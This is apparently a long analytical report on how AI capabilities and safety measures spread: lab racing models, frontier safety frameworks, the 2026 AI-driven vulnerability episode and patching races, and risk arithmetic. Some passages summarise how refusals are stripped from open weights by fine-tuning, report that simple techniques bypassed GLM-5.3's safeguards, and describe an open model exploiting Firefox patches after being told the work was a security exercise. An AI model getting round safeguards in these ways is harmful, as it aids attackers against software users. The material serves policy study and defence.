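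Models differ on whether more competition makes each firm less careful. If the worked example above has n firms instead of two, each accepts a risk of (n − 1)/(n + n²d). When d is 2, each of ten firms accepts a risk of only 4.3%, compared with 10% for each of two, because a firm with a one-in-ten chance of the prize has less to gain from taking risks. The total risk still rises from 19% to 35%, because more firms could cause a disaster. A government that judged safety by counting careful companies would miss this increase.

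Competition can also make firms wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms deploy too early when being first brings a large advantage, but may hold back when they can learn from a rival's experiments instead of running their own. A premature race is more likely if the firms' systems are similar.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the takeoff model from the work on rival countries to three competing laboratories. As before, reaching AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months at full speed in the model, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a single rule capped the share of compute each laboratory could spend on research at the level best for the group, it would take 69 months and the risk would be 4.1%.

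Gan separates two reasons why the laboratories go faster than this. Each bears only a third of the extra danger it creates, and each wants to win a commercial prize. At racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce the total hazard by 8.3 percentage points. Given Gan's discount rate of 0.25% a month, a laboratory that ignored two-thirds of the danger but did not care about winning would wait another month if that reduced the hazard by at least about 0.75 points. The prize must account for the difference. Gan did not measure how strongly laboratories want to win, but set the strength of this motive at the level that makes laboratories in the model spend half their compute on research. The conclusion therefore holds only if real laboratories would choose to race that fast.

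A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would. In Gan's model, its rivals slow down only partly, and with some kinds of prize they may not slow down at all. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find, however, that if a firm can convincingly commit to more safety work, its competitors should slow down too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. People in the experiment chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe option. A company that slows down also falls behind, so it may later find its commitment harder to keep.

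### The spread of frontier safety frameworks

The frontier safety framework is the safety practice whose spread is easiest to count. It is a published policy that explains how a developer will handle severe risks from its most capable models. A typical framework lists dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and describes how the developer will test for them. It also states which safeguards the developer will add if a model comes close to having one of these abilities, and when the developer will stop if the safeguards are not good enough. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) groups these contents into risk assessment, risk reduction and governance.

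The counts of company policies below come from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The dates of the state laws come from *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the think tank CSIS compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes.

| Date | Development |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI companies begin publishing frameworks |
| May 2024 | 16 companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish one; four more join later |
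| August 2024 | METR's first comparison covers three frameworks |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes a stricter bill, S.B. 1047 |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs S.B. 53, which requires frameworks |
| December 2025 | 12 companies have published frameworks; New York's governor signs the RAISE Act |
| By June 2026 | Illinois approves S.B. 315 |
| September 2026 | Six companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House |

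The number of safety frameworks rose from three to 12 in 16 months, which is fast for a practice that brings in no revenue. But at least eight of the 20 companies that made the Seoul promise had no framework on METR's list. Most of the growth also came after governments had asked for frameworks, so it is weak evidence that developers copy each other's safety practices without outside pressure. An adoption curve fitted to these few points would be a poor basis for forecasting what developers that never signed a commitment will do.

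The frameworks also differ in what they contain. METR counted how many of the 12 included each of the main elements.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for models in use | 12 |
| Plans for internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Defined levels of dangerous capability | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
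| Tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The elements that could set a developer back most are less common than the general ones. A company that promises to halt development could lose its lead, which is a much greater risk than it takes by promising some oversight. This pattern fits the idea that the alignment tax affects which measures spread, although the frameworks come from very different companies. Nvidia, for example, mainly makes chips, and its framework and Cohere's concentrate on risks in particular fields rather than catastrophes.

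Laws followed a similar pattern. CSIS finds that the strictest proposals failed, while more modest ones that resembled what companies were already doing passed. S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, a requirement that none of the newer state bills include. Lawmakers also removed a requirement for outside evaluation from S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act, though Illinois kept it. The European Union's AI Act goes further than any of these states. It requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against attack, and a voluntary code of practice gives more detail.

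In the terms of the Bass model, these laws extend adoption to only some of the developers that might never have volunteered. S.B. 53 and the final version of the RAISE Act apply to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and whose developers earn at least $500 million a year. According to CSIS, Epoch AI's estimates in May 2026 put only three models above that level of compute and about 15 more between it and the European threshold of 10^25. Anthropic's figures for its 2026 models suggest that capable models can fall below the American threshold. European officials can partly solve this problem by designating a smaller model as dangerous.

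### Publishing a policy and carrying it out

A count of frameworks measures what developers have promised. S.B. 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, so a company that ignores its own policy breaks the law. But because the company still writes the policy, it can comply more easily by promising less. All 12 frameworks also allow for later changes.

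The available evidence on whether developers carry out their policies is discouraging. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for abilities linked to large-scale dangers such as biological terrorism. The Midas Project's tracker, which grades companies on how well they have kept the Seoul commitments, gave Anthropic a B− and the other leading developers a C or worse. Both groups campaign for stronger safety measures, and a company may do some tests without reporting them. Even so, if 12 companies have a framework and fewer than half of the leading ones report substantial testing, counting frameworks greatly overstates how far the practice has spread.

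Outsiders can easily check some parts of a framework, such as whether a company published a test report before it released a model. Few can tell whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's full abilities, or whether thieves could copy its weights. A requirement for outside evaluation, like the one in Illinois, matters because the developer is otherwise often the only one that knows whether it kept its promise.

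Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which relies on the companies themselves to carry it out. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in the Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so each company would gain as much from racing as before. Audits might still lead companies to do more safety work. In Gan's model, however, even requiring every laboratory to devote a quarter of its compute to safety, five times the usual amount, would reduce the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6% if they kept racing.

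### Why safeguards do not spread with capability

Even if a leading developer adopts and carries out every measure in its framework, its safeguards protect only the copies of the model that it controls. Other people can get the same capability without some or all of those safeguards through an open release, theft, distillation or another developer's own research.

Monitoring and access limits are part of the service that runs a closed model. A file of weights doesn't include the programs that check requests for misuse or verify who is asking. A company that hosts an open-weight model can add its own monitoring, but a user who objects can use the model elsewhere.

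Trained refusals come with the weights, because the developer taught the model to refuse by adjusting them, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. Further training on examples of the model answering harmful requests can weaken or remove the refusals. This takes far less compute than the original training because the model already has the knowledge it needs to answer. If the developer later fixes a weakness, the fix reaches only those who install the new version.

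A developer can instead try to leave the dangerous ability out of the model, for example by removing certain texts from its training data. This should last longer than a refusal, because the user has to teach the model something new. It can also reduce performance more, since the knowledge that helps an attacker often helps a defender or a scientist too. Results so far are mixed at best. Moonshot reportedly tried to reduce Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, but the model still performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5.

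Distillation and independent research pass on even less of the original developer's safety work. A follower that trains its model on another model's answers may pick up some of that model's refusals, but it decides whether to keep them. A follower that develops the capability independently has to build its own safeguards and bear the alignment tax. If it competes mainly on price, or if its customers prefer a model that never refuses, it has little reason to do so. Safety measures can therefore become common at the frontier while the most dangerous copies of last year's models have none.

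Keeping weights closed also encourages laboratories to race, because secrecy lets them get ahead of one another. In Gan's model of competing laboratories, if each published all its capability research immediately, none could gain a lead, and each would bear the full danger of its own progress. They would then slow to the pace that a common rule would set, even without a regulator. But the model counts only the danger from AI that escapes its developers' control, not the harm that people could do with what the laboratories publish. Gan also notes that real releases come late and that laboratories keep some of their research private. Openness in practice would therefore only partly reduce the pressure to race, whereas releasing a model ends monitoring of it immediately and permanently.

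## Cyber defence in 2026 as a test of safety against spread

Hacking is the first dangerous capability that people have been able to track as both it and the defences against it spread. In April 2026, hacking ability rose sharply in two closed models. Their developers gave selected defenders early access, and open-weight models with weaker safeguards reached comparable levels later in the year. These events are the closest thing so far to a test of whether defences can spread faster than a dangerous capability.

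### From April to November

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and restricts it to selected defenders, a scheme called Project Glasswing |
| 22 May | Anthropic reports that it and its partners have found more than 10,000 serious flaws |
| June | Anthropic admits more partners; the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries issue a call to action |
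| Mid-August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and gives it to selected security partners |
| Late August | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights |
| Late October | A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, including PHP2Shell and GitLab |
| 4 November | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro |

Forecasters had little warning of the April jump. According to The Decoder, AISI estimated in November 2025 that hacking ability was doubling about every eight months, and later shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed far above both trends.

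Anthropic then tried what Pilz and colleagues had proposed, using a leading developer's model to build defences before others could train a similar one. In April it gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, most of which make software that many others depend on. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) describes the programme's expansion in June. OpenAI set up a similar programme, Daybreak.

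Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 for this kind of work by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai says the model scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both at turning flaws into working exploits. Z.ai published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The reporters Baptista and Chen write that the company argued open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. It also added filters, monitoring and trained refusals.

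Those safeguards seem to have been weak. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their main conclusion matches other evidence. In September, CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Fasano and colleagues thought defenders no longer had a head start.

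### A simple race

Suppose that the share of systems without a patch halves every h months, and that defenders have a window of w months. The share still exposed when the window closes is

2^(−w/h).

If the window is five months, about 31% of systems remain exposed when h is 3, and about 3% when h is 1. These values of h are invented, and the length of the window is a judgement that depends on which open-weight model one considers comparable to Mythos Preview.

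| End of the window | Length | Exposed if h = 3 | Exposed if h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, by late June | About 2.5 months | 56% | 18% |
| GLM-5.3, late August | About 5 months | 31% | 3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, early November | About 7 months | 20% | 1% |

Some commentators thought the window had closed by June. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) read the Five Eyes warning as a sign that governments no longer believed they could keep such abilities from malicious users. June is probably too early, since GLM-5.2 was well behind on AISI's simulated networks, however good it was at finding bugs. November may be too late, because GLM-5.3 could build exploits unaided by then. Five months is a reasonable middle estimate of the window's length.

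The formula is too optimistic in two ways. It assumes that a patch exists on the first day, and that everyone installs it eventually. If someone needs d months to find the flaw, report it and write the fix, and a share c of systems never receives it, the exposed share becomes

c + (1 − c) × 2^(−(w−d)/h).

In the faster case, where h is 1 and w is 5, the exposed share rises from 3% to about 33% if d is 3 and c is 10%. A three-month delay is realistic because researchers usually give a software maker up to 90 days before they publish a flaw. Like the ceiling in the Bass model, c sets a limit that more time cannot overcome.

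Both formulas also cover only one flaw at a time, while an attacker can choose among many. A typical organisation had to fix 16 flaws that attackers were already using in 2025, up from 11 the year before, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. If each of the 16 had an independent 3% chance of still being open, the organisation would have about a 40% chance of having at least one open. At 31% each, it would almost certainly have one. In reality, an organisation that neglects one patch tends to neglect others, so the chances are not independent and the danger is concentrated in fewer organisations.

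### How fast organisations patch

The best measurements of h come from Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers more than 13,000 organisations. It looks at flaws that the American cybersecurity agency CISA lists as known to have been exploited by attackers. According to Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In*, the report found that 60% to 70% of the vulnerable copies were still open after one week, even at the best-run organisations, and 35% were still open after 28 days.

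The exposed share's fall to between 60% and 70% in a week implies a halving time, h, of 10 to 14 days, and its fall to 35% over the next three weeks implies an h of 21 to 27 days. The halving time rises probably because the organisations and machines that are easiest to update are updated first. If the later rate held for the rest of a five-month window, only about 1% of copies would remain exposed. On this evidence, an h of one month is not too optimistic for installing a patch that already exists.

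That 1% is an extrapolation from four weeks to five months, and other figures in the report suggest that patching keeps slowing down. Organisations completely fixed only 26% of the listed flaws, leaving at least one vulnerable copy of each of the others. The typical time to fix a flaw completely rose from 32 days to 43. CISA's list is also a favourable case, because organisations know that attackers are using these flaws and have reason to fix them first.

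CPO Magazine notes that the data run from November 2024 to October 2025, so they predate Mythos Preview, but they show a workload growing faster than the capacity to deal with it. Security Point Break (2026) reports that organisations proactively fixed about 30% more vulnerable copies in 2025 than in 2024, while the number of vulnerable copies rose by 78%, from 296 million to 527 million. If the time to fix a flaw is proportional to workload divided by capacity, it should have risen by about 37%, and it rose by 34%. The close match is partly luck, since the figures count somewhat different things, but it supports the idea that h depends on how many flaws people find. An AI model that finds ten times as many flaws could therefore slow the repair of each one, unless AI also speeds up repairs.

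A single value of h also hides large differences between kinds of equipment. In SecureWorld's *Alert*, a commentator named Gallagher argues that cheap offensive AI will do the most harm to old security cameras, door controls and building ventilation systems. Their owners often don't know exactly what they have installed, and rarely patch it. A hospital may update its office computers within a month but leave its ventilation controller unpatched for years.

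### What defenders did with the window

Finding flaws almost immediately stopped being the hard part of cyber defence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

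Companies that own their code could also fix it fairly quickly. The security company Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into a single release. Businesses using Anthropic's publicly available Opus 4.7 patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, so defenders outside Glasswing could make progress with a weaker model.

Open-source software fared much worse. Volunteers maintain a lot of it, and companies build it into their own products. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but if that average covers only patched flaws, it leaves out those taking the longest to fix.

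Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger about five months into the project. Of 26,153 findings, 9.8% had reached a maintainer. Before reporting a finding, someone had to check that the flaw was real, that an attacker could reach it, and that nobody had already fixed it. Among the findings that both Claude and maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical severity, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

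Anthropic's ledger listed 202 fixes and 2,096 reports still without a confirmed fix, while its dashboard showed 421 fixes. Maintainers had therefore fixed between 9% and 18% of the reports they had received. Even if they had held the average report for only a month, an 18% share would imply a halving time of about 3.4 months, longer than in the slow case in the table above. That estimate excludes the time users take to install the fixes.

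By November the project looked even further behind. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings, 217 of them marked as fixed in the ledger. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, which a huge number of other programs use to transfer data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received from Anthropic's scanner.

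These numbers cover only part of the work, so they may understate how well the window was used. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German reply to VulnCheck, points out that outsiders can see only what Anthropic reports to open-source projects. If Microsoft or Cisco uses Mythos to find a flaw in its own product and quietly fixes it, the ledger doesn't include the fix. Dividing 217 by 37,966 is also a poor measure of how fast maintainers work, because they cannot fix flaws that nobody has told them about. The security expert Bruce Schneier complains mainly, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that Anthropic releases too few details for anyone to judge its claims.

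Money and staff can partly relieve the shortage of repair capacity. Poireault's (2026) *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* reports that Red Hat, an IBM subsidiary that sells open-source software, fixed 400 open-source vulnerabilities through its Lightwell project and opened the project to all its customers. That is about as many as Anthropic's dashboard showed for Glasswing in September. But CIS's *Security Stagflation* describes how Curl and the Internet Bug Bounty, which paid people for reporting flaws, closed their programmes because they could not keep up with the reports.

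### Attacking a flaw before users receive the fix

Publishing a fix for open-source software can help attackers, because anyone can compare the new code with the old and look for the flaw. Users remain exposed until the fix reaches them, an interval security researchers call the patch gap. Exploiting this gap used to take a skilled person a lot of time, so few attackers tried.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), published on 30 October, Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model had changed this. The researchers acted as an unsophisticated attacker and gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each version of Firefox came out. The model had up to 48 hours per version to produce a working attack in an offline copy of the system. An attack succeeded if it read a file on the test computer after the user did nothing more than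 visit a web page.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Computing cost about $1,000 per version, but Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work overall, including building the test environment and early trials. For someone starting from nothing, that averages about $17,000 per version across the six, and each further version would cost much less. No provider's safeguards stopped the work, which the researchers had described to the model as a security exercise.

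Six successes in six attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as 54%, and the attempts were not fully independent. Attacks on the most recent versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so the same approach should now be harder. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome all failed, at a cost of around $100,000. The researchers do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might have succeeded.

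In the simple race, defenders shorten h by installing patches faster. During the patch gap, h hardly matters because there is nothing to install yet. Firefox and Chrome now release updates weekly. Suppose each fix becomes public at a random moment in the week and ships at the end of the week. An attacker who needs 48 hours would beat the update for 71% of fixes, and one who needs 12 hours would beat it for 93%. With daily releases, the slower attacker would always be too late, but the faster one would still beat the update for half of the fixes. Ament and colleagues recommend releasing faster and keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. Keeping fixes private is difficult for projects whose volunteers work in public.

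Mozilla had early access to Mythos Preview and used it to help fix 271 flaws in Firefox. Months later, in the autumn, an open-weight model still broke six releases in a row. The earlier fixes may well have made those attacks harder, and they might have prevented others. But if one of the best-placed defenders was still exposed after a five-month head start, fixing old flaws during that time is not enough, because new code brings new flaws and each fix starts another, much shorter race between attackers and defenders.

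### Whether defenders coped

So many serious vulnerabilities became public in late October that people began to call the month "Black October". One set, PHP2Shell, required several organisations to coordinate their fixes and announcements. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, sees a familiar problem, like the flaw that Dan Kaminsky found in the internet's address system, "but with AI sprinkles on top". Moussouris expects many more such cases because people using AI are now checking the same basic code at the same time.

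A surge in vulnerability disclosures could mean that defenders are clearing a backlog of flaws, that software is in more danger than anyone had realised, or both. Each disclosure means that somebody has found a flaw, and often that a fix exists. The number of successful attacks would be better evidence, but victims often hide attacks or never notice them.

A few weeks earlier, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, had argued that an accidental open release of Mythos in April would have left the world "more or less fine". GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence of change. On this view, people who warned of catastrophe had made a testable prediction, and it was failing. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, for instance, had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster".

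In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written after the October disclosures, Lambert (2026) mostly stood by the argument but admitted being nervous about it. Lambert now thought "fine" was the wrong word for an expensive and difficult change in how the whole industry handles software, and gave more credit to those in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability without predicting collapse. The disruption had so far hit companies that run large digital services, and public infrastructure was still working. Reports of strain on emergency security teams looked to Lambert like "the system working".

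Lambert's best argument is that a working exploit is only one step in a harmful attack. An attacker who can break Firefox still has to get people to visit the malicious page, use what it steals and avoid being caught. AI makes some of these steps easier, but failing at any one of them defeats the whole attack. VulnCheck knew of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, which is consistent with this argument. But most of the 442 had presumably been fixed or nearly fixed, so the count is weak evidence about flaws that attackers found for themselves.

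Hackers took billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in the largest known theft of the month, but this is weak evidence for either side. Lambert gives it little weight because such exchanges have a long history of losses. Several of the biggest earlier cryptocurrency thefts began when attackers deceived employees, a method that depends much less on finding new software flaws.

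A quiet September also doesn't test Lambert's original claim, which was about an open release in April, before most defenders had done anything. The actual open release came in late August, after some of the most important software companies had spent almost five months making repairs. If little went wrong, the early access may have worked, or the danger may have been small from the start. These explanations lead to opposite advice about the next restricted model, and we can't tell from the events of 2026 which is right.

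Schneier denies that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, restricting it helped defenders very little, which would favour the second explanation. His view is plausible for finding flaws alone, given how much businesses managed with Opus 4.7. It is less convincing for complete attacks, because Mythos Preview was the first model to get all the way through AISI's test networks. Comparing companies that had early access with similar ones that did not would help to settle the matter, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

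The evidence counts fairly strongly against two extreme predictions. Open-weight models with roughly the abilities of Mythos did not bring down essential services within two months of release, and early access did not make even well-run software safe from them. But two months is a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool. If they adopt technology as unevenly as the firms in the European surveys do, most had probably not yet tried it. The frontier has since moved again with the OpenAI models that solved Zero Energy, so defenders already have another window to use.

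### How far the lesson carries to biology

Software unusually favours defenders. A company can test a patch by running the attack again, then copy it to millions of machines at almost no cost. Vaccines and drugs take longer to deploy because they have to go through trials, factories and clinics, and a better AI model can only partly shorten the time each of these takes.

COVID-19 gives a rough idea of the difference. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first widely used vaccines about 11 months later. It took roughly another 11 months for half of the world's population to receive a first dose, so d and h in the formula above are both about 11 months. A five-month window would close before anyone had been vaccinated. Even a two-year window would leave about 44% of people without a dose, and roughly 30% never received one. This was by far the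 fastest vaccine programme in history, and it had almost unlimited funding.

Early access to a model would also be less useful to biologists than it was to Mozilla. Software developers can let a model attack their own product thousands of times and fix whatever it breaks. Nobody can responsibly run such tests with a dangerous pathogen, and identifying possible weapons does not produce cures for them. Pilz and colleagues give an extreme example of this problem, a toxic agent that a better protein model cannot counter.

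Attackers face delays in biology too. Someone who downloads a model that can design a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, whereas someone who downloads GLM-5.3 can start hacking the same day. The time between an open-weight model's release and the first serious attack could therefore be much longer in biology than in hacking. How much longer depends on how well AI can replace hands-on experience, which lags between test scores don't measure. Only one group would need to succeed, and a contagious pathogen would then spread without further effort from them.

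The defences most likely to be ready in time are those that do not depend on knowing the pathogen, such as screening DNA orders, stockpiling masks and improving ventilation. Governments can start on these before the window opens, without waiting for a restricted model to reveal a specific danger. But these measures need the slow, physical adoption that Gallagher describes for cameras and ventilation controllers. Glasswing is a poor guide to how long that would take, because it dealt with software that companies could update centrally.

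Defenders may not get a warning like October 2026 in biology, either. Hackers attack somebody every day, so a change in their abilities should show up in thousands of small incidents, and defenders can adjust. Biological attacks are so rare that several years without one would be weak evidence that defences were keeping up.

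## What the models assume in common, and where they differ

In fields such as biology, attacks are too rare to show whether defences are keeping up, so forecasts depend almost entirely on models. The models described so far were built to answer different questions, so a forecaster can't simply take a speed from one to fill a gap in another.

| Model | What spreads | Who adopts | What sets the speed | Evidence for the parameters | Safety against capability |
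|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bass curve | A product or safety measure | People and firms | Spontaneous adoption and imitation | Counts of past adopters | A measure that few adopt unprompted trails by years |
| Slow workplace adoption | AI use at work | Employers and workers | Reorganisation and regulation | Surveys and the history of electric power | Institutions have time to prepare for harms that need wide use |
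| Boom and bust | Demand for linked technologies | Markets | Investment and progress in related technologies | Illustrative values | Not covered |
| Cost threshold | The ability to train a dangerous model | Developers | Falling training costs | Trends in chip prices and algorithms | Leaders meet each danger first and can build defences |
| Measured lag | A test score | The next group of developers | Not modelled | Release dates and test results | Defenders get a few months |
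| Leader and follower | Capability | A rival country | Own research and learning from the leader | Mostly one group's judgements | A pause helps if safety research continues |
| Safety-performance tradeoff | Safety techniques | Competing developers | Not modelled | Invented values | Developers may turn safety gains into capability |
| Waiting to learn | A risky technology | Sectors of the economy | What society learns while no disaster happens | Illustrative values | Faster improvement can justify slower adoption |
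| Patching race | Software fixes | Owners of computer systems | Time to write and install fixes | Breach data and project ledgers | Installing fixes is faster than writing them |

Researchers have plenty of data on the ordinary use of AI, but only the lag measurements and the patching race use data on a dangerous capability or the defences against it. Of the models in the table, only the leader and follower model has both capability and safety knowledge building up over time. Its inputs include how much the follower learns from the leader, which Gan inferred, and how much a month of safety research achieves, which nobody has measured.

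### Whether the same thing keeps spreading

A Bass curve counts everyone who has adopted a product as having the same thing. This is often untrue of AI, even for a single named model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that an updated version of Claude Mythos Preview was better at hacking than the version AISI tested earlier. The updated version completed the test network The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and was the first model to complete a second, Cooling Tower. A lag measured from the model's announcement would therefore start from the wrong date for that ability.

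Models can change even more once people outside the developer have them. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) distinguishes who can use a system as it stands from how easily people can modify it. Someone with the weights can train a model further for a new purpose or use it to train a smaller model that runs on cheaper machines. A capability can therefore spread through derived models that nobody counts as copies of the original.

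Later modification of AI models causes the most trouble for the cost-threshold model and for measured lags. Both fix a date when an actor gets a capability, but modification may let the actor get it earlier. Counts of safety measures have a similar problem, because a filter designed for one AI model may fail on modified versions of it. The patching race is least affected, because the fix for a given flaw stays the same while people install it, although attackers can move on to another flaw.

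### Smooth progress

A trend can fit past models closely and still fail to predict the next one. AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Leaving out any one model moved the estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 still broke the trend.

Faster progress also turns the same lag in months into a larger gap in ability. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every eight months, a follower five months behind can handle tasks about 65% as long as the leader can, but only about 48% as long if it doubles every 4.7 months.

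Small differences in ability can also have large effects. Pilz and colleagues point out that in zero-sum contests, such as share trading or court cases, a slightly better AI model may win most of the rewards. The same may be true of attackers and defenders, since a defence that is slightly too weak can fail completely.

Smooth curves are especially misleading when there are few potential adopters, such as a handful of malicious groups. Langrené and colleagues describe a version of the Bass model in which each adoption happens at a random time. Its results approach the usual smooth curve as the market grows, so the difference hardly matters with a million customers.

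Suppose 20 groups would use a dangerous capability, and that their adoption follows the average Bass coefficients of 0.03 and 0.38. The smooth curve reaches its first adopter after 1.3 years. In the random version of the model, there is a 10% chance that the first group acts within about two months, and a 10% chance that none has acted after 3.8 years. If one group is enough to cause a catastrophe, this range is more useful to a forecaster than the curve's single date.

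### Safety and capability on separate curves

The danger comes from organisations that have an AI tool without the measure that makes it safe. Comparing separate adoption curves for the tool and the measure does not show how many of these organisations there are. The earlier example made this comparison, with a tool that reached half its market after 6.5 years and a safety measure that took 9.5.

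If adopting the tool and adopting the safety measure are unrelated decisions, 4% of organisations have the tool without the measure after one year, 29% after five, 36% after ten and 10% after 15. This exposed share rises for years even though adoption of the measure never stops growing. If the decisions are related, the exposed share after ten years could range from 26%, when every organisation with the measure also has the tool, to 45%, when the measure goes first to organisations without the tool.

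There are good reasons to expect a connection. A cautious hospital may refuse to install the tool until it has the safety measure, which would reduce exposure. Competition can increase exposure instead. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a model in which developers use safer techniques to justify more performance.

Attack and defence also often depend on the same system. Corsi and colleagues note that restricting access to a model can keep it from defenders as well as attackers. They add that attacking usually takes less coordination than defending, so the same release may help attackers sooner. A forecaster who assumes the release helps both sides at the same time would miss the defenders' delay.

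Gan includes both safety and capability but assumes that safety research never speeds up capability. The cost-threshold model has no safety variable. Its hopeful conclusion, that leaders can use better models for defence, depends on decisions by developers and governments that the equations leave out.

### A rising safe share and a rising risk

If a single failure can cause a disaster, the risk depends on how many unsafe developers remain and how dangerous each one is. A rise in the share of developers that follow good safety practices therefore doesn't always mean that risk has fallen, though people naturally read it that way.

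Suppose 200 developers can build a dangerous model and 95% of them are safe, which for now means they pose no risk. Each of the other ten independently has a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster that year is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. Later, 400 developers have the capability and 97% are safe. Twelve are now unsafe, so the chance of a disaster has risen to about 22%.

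In general, with N developers, a safe share s and a yearly risk r from each unsafe developer, the total is

1 − (1 − r)^(N(1 − s)).

| Capable developers | Safe share | Unsafe developers | Chance of a disaster in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 95% | 10 | 18% |
| 400 | 97% | 12 | 22% |
| 400 | 97.5% | 10 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 20 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 10 | 18% |

To keep the risk level, the unsafe share has to halve every time the number of developers doubles. The Bass equation shows how hard that is. If the number of developers grows at a rate n, and newcomers are as likely to be safe as everyone else, the number of unsafe developers grows at the rate

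n − (p + qF).

With coefficients of 0.01 and 0.38 for the safety measure, when half of developers have adopted it, the unsafe group stops growing only if the total number of developers rises by less than 22% a year. Close to full adoption, the limit is 48%. If the number of capable developers doubled every year, the number of unsafe ones would keep rising until that growth slowed. Newcomers may also be less safe than average because they have less money and experience.

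The example has so far assumed, too generously, that safe developers pose no risk. Suppose instead that each has a 0.05% chance of causing a disaster in a year, a fortieth of the risk from an unsafe developer. If all 400 developers were safe, the total risk would still be 18%, the same as from the original ten unsafe ones. So even if every developer adopts a good but imperfect safety measure, a large risk can remain if enough developers have the capability.

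The unsafe developers may also differ in risk. Suppose nine of the original ten have a yearly risk of 0.2% each and the tenth has 18%. The average is still about 2%. Persuading the nine to become safe would raise the safe share from 95% to 99.5%, but the total risk would fall only from about 20% to 18%. Persuading the tenth instead would cut the total risk to about 2% but barely change the safe share. This is a serious problem for voluntary measures, because the developers hardest to persuade may be the most dangerous.

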